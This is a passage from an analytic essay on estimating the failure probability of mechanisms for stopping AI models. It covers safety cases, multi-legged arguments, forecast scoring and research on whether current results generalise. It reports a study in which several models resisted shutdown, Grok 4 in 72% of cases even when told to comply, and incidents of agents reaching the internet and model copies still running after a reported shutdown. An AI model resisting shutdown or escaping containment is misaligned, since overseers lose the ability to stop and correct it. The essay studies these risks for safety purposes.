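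P(failure) = P(sound) × P(failure if sound) + P(unsound) × P(failure if unsound)

Suppose a company claims a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1 in 1,000, but there is a 5% chance that its argument is unsound, in which case the mechanism would fail 30% of the time. The corrected PFD is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 1.6%. This is about 16 times the claimed figure, and about 94% of the corrected PFD comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

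| Claimed PFD | Corrected PFD |
|---|---|
| 17% (the invented fault tree) | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% |
| Zero | 1.5% |

The correction barely changes a modest claim, but it is much larger than the PFD in an ambitious one. A company that improved its calculated PFD from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would gain almost nothing unless it also made its argument more trustworthy. To bring the corrected figure below 1 in 500, it would need to be about 99.7% sure that the argument was sound.

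The 5% and the 30% are guesses, and changing them changes the result. Using 1% and 10% would give 0.2%, while 10% and 50% would give 5%. Even the lower result is twice the claimed PFD, and leaving out the correction means guessing that the argument is certainly sound. A company can replace the guesses with evidence, for example by counting how many of its earlier reliability claims turned out to rest on a mistake.

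Tests can shrink the correction quickly. If an unsound argument meant a PFD of exactly 30%, a mechanism with that PFD would have less than a 3% chance of passing ten realistic tests. After ten successes, the chance that the argument is unsound would fall from 5% to 0.15%, and the corrected PFD would fall from 1.6% to about 1 in 690. This works only if the tests would expose the flaw. If the flaw is that real emergencies differ from the drills, the corrected PFD stays at 1.6% after ten successful drills.

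### Two arguments for one claim

A company can also support the same claim in two separate ways, which engineers call a multi-legged argument. Suppose that a fault tree and a record of tests each support a PFD of 1 in 1,000, that each argument has a 5% chance of being unsound, and that one sound argument is enough. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%, and the corrected PFD falls from 1.6% to about 0.18%.

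But both arguments may depend on the same inventory of running copies. An incomplete inventory would make a failed test look like a success and cause the analyst to underestimate stray copies in the fault tree. If each argument's 5% chance of being unsound includes a 2% chance that the inventory is badly wrong, the chance that both are unsound is 2.1%. The corrected PFD is then 0.7%, so the second argument only about halves the estimated risk. The worry is reasonable, since in July OpenAI found another version of a model running six days after staff had reported everything in that family shut down.

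In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) mathematically analysed two-legged arguments, which support a claim with two lines of evidence. In one plausible example, adding the second argument cut doubt about the claim to a third of its previous level. In other cases, a second argument that seemed entirely favourable reduced confidence, because it raised the probability that both arguments relied on the same faulty assumption. A long run of successful tests can also reduce confidence when the tests may be correlated.

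A second argument helps a company most when it could fail only for different reasons than the first. In this example, the company might compare the inventory with cloud bills or electricity use, which don't depend on anyone having listed the copies correctly.

### Safety cases

A safety case sets out all such arguments in one document. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "staff can stop every copy of this model within 30 minutes", and breaks it into the smaller claims it depends on. Test results, calculations and expert judgements support each smaller claim.

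Several researchers have proposed putting a probability on each smaller claim in a safety case and combining these into a probability for the top claim. Murray and colleagues, who review these proposals, note that the top claim can be highly credible only if every claim under it is extremely credible. If a safety case needs 20 smaller claims to be true, and each is independently 99% likely, the top claim is 82% likely. For the top claim to be 95% likely, each smaller claim would have to be 99.7% likely.

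They also warn that simple ways of combining the figures often assume independence without good reason. Without that assumption, 20 claims at 99% each give the top claim a probability between 80%, if the doubts never overlap, and 99%, if they always do.

Confidence in a claim about a PFD is different from the PFD itself. Suppose the top claim is that the PFD is 1 in 1,000, and the company is 82% confident in it. If the mechanism would fail 30% of the time when the claim is false, the faulty-argument correction gives a PFD of about 5.5%, roughly 55 times the claimed figure. Reporting only "1 in 1,000" would therefore badly mislead readers.

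OpenAI described safety cases as "an aspirational north star" in its guidelines of September 2026, and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, gives details of the process:

- A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and assesses the risk independently. The training team has to respond.
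- The senior reviewers include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the training run.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time.
- If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, the company carries out a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The dissenting report could include a second opinion on how likely the argument is to be wrong, which the faulty-argument correction needs. The report would be even more useful if its writer had to state that probability before seeing the training team's figure.

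The automatic pause would probably not have helped with the agent that reached the internet on 20 September, because staff acknowledged that alert promptly but took hours to end the run. A rule that paused the run until somebody had ruled out a real problem would cover such a case, but it would also cause more unnecessary pauses.

### Whether to use numbers at all

People who distrust these figures have good reasons. A guess of 5% looks the same as a measurement of 5%, and the caveats tend to disappear as the figure passes from engineers to managers to regulators. A required target also gives staff a reason to adjust their guesses until the total meets it. If the greatest danger is something nobody has thought of, a careful calculation of the other risks may give false reassurance.

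Murray and colleagues reply that verbal estimates are worse than numerical ones because nobody can show that a verbal estimate was wrong. An assessor who writes that a risk will increase "significantly" can defend that statement whatever happens, but one who predicts a tenfold increase has to explain the error if no increase appears. Numbers also show where experts disagree, since two engineers may both call a failure "unlikely" when one means 1 in 5 and the other 1 in 1,000.

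The decision to go ahead with a training run also implies an upper limit on the PFD. Suppose a company expects one demand during the run, and a failed stop would cost 200 times as much as cancelling the run. Going ahead makes sense only if the PFD is below 1 in 200, so a manager who approves the run without an estimate is still assuming that it is.

The reply seems right for most of the stop chain, where the company can take measurements or at least test its guesses. It is weaker for an opponent more capable than any tester. An honest assessor might then give a range too wide to support a decision, and it would be better to say so than to pick a number from the middle. For everything else, companies could avoid much of the danger of false precision by publishing a range and labelling each input as measured, calculated or judged.

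### Evidence from today's systems and more capable ones

Experts disagree most about whether results from current models apply to much more capable ones. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines the claim that it would be hard to design a competent AI agent that lets people shut it down when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will too, but he denies that this is strong evidence about catastrophic cases.

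His main example is the shutdown experiment by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish. Under the original instructions, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When a prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else brought Grok 4 down to 2%. Thorstad gives four reasons not to generalise from these results:

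- Nothing harmful would have happened if the models had kept working.
- It was one study of one task.
- Most of the persistent resistance came from one of the 13 models.
- In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to comply, or gave the reason for the shutdown.

The first two reasons apply equally to reassuring results. If a harmless maths task can't show that a future system would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, it can't show that the system would comply either, even though the twelve models tested mostly did. The 2% also matters for a PFD estimate whether or not catastrophe is at stake, because a stop that relies on the model's cooperation and fails one time in 50 could not support a PFD of 1 in 100.

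Thorstad also criticises mathematical arguments that resistance to shutdown is likely. A theorem by Krakovna and Kramar assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, so its good behaviour in training is no evidence of how it will behave in new situations. Thorstad replies that models learn general concepts, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake. This is a good reason to expect some evidence from training to carry over, but how much has to be measured and could change with each new model.

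Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, approaches the problem from the other side by asking what would have to be true for a safeguard to keep working as AI becomes more capable. He considers giving an AI system the primary goal of being shut down, and making the off switch reachable only to a system that is approaching dangerous abilities. Such a system would then turn itself off before it could do harm. He shows that this would prevent dangerous AI if four assumptions hold:

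1. People foresee every dangerous ability, and arrange for some weaker ability to be enough to reach the switch.
2. Capability rises in small enough steps that developers test a system between the weaker level and the dangerous one before building anything stronger.
3. That system really does turn itself off at once.
4. People then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong" and offers them mainly to show how hard a foolproof design would be. He especially doubts the last one, since people may be tempted to make the switch harder to reach and carry on. In July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests before it understood why agents had got online, a small example of carrying on in this way.

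Most of these assumptions also matter for ordinary stop mechanisms. A company that tests its monitor on one model and relies on it for the next assumes that the next model has no dangerous ability that the tests missed, and that the step between the two models is small. Thorstad's doubts and Conitzer's assumptions both mean that anyone who extrapolates must justify it, whether the conclusion is alarming or comforting. As with reused test records, the power switch requires less justification than detection, containment or cooperation.

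Before testing each new model, a company's safety team could use the old model's results to predict how often the monitor will miss planted incidents, and then compare the prediction with the new results. Even after five successful predictions in a row, the chance of the next prediction being badly wrong could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence, but argument about future systems can't provide even that bound.

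### Checking the estimates

Forecasts are useful as evidence only if people write them down before they know the result. Before each drill, the people giving estimates should record the probability that the stop will succeed and when they expect the alert, the decision and the shutdown of the last copy. They should not share these forecasts with the staff taking part.

The logarithmic score is a good way to grade these forecasts. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecaster does best on average by stating an honest belief. Suppose one engineer puts the chance of failure at 17% for each of 12 monthly drills, another puts it at 2%, and two drills fail. These results were 14 times as probable under the 17% forecasts as under the 2% forecasts, which is strong evidence for the first engineer's estimate over the second's after only a year.

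The Brier score, a common alternative, is the squared difference between the forecast probability of failure and the result (1 for a failure, 0 for a success). It hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If a stop fails, someone who forecast a 1 in 100 chance of failure gets a penalty of 0.98, and someone who forecast 1 in 10,000 gets 1.00, although the second forecast was far worse.

When failures are rare, it takes many demands to test a forecast of their probability, whichever scoring rule is used. The table shows how many demands without a failure are needed to favour the lower of two forecasts by 20 to 1.

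| Forecasts to compare | Demands needed | Time with monthly drills | Time with hourly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 | 32 | Under 3 years | Under 2 days |
| 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 | 332 | 28 years | 2 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 3,327 | 277 years | 20 weeks |

Monthly drills can therefore distinguish a bad forecast for the whole chain from a fairly good one, but only the hourly machinery tests can check more ambitious forecasts.

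Forecasts of the individual steps can be checked much sooner, because every drill produces an alert time, a decision time and a count of surviving copies, even when the stop succeeds. After 20 such forecasts, the company also has seed questions about its own mechanism to use in Cooke's method. Murray and colleagues plan a similar check of their cyberattack models by publicly recording predictions before other researchers measure how much AI helps people carry out the tasks. They caution that agreement between two methods is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, since both methods may be wrong.
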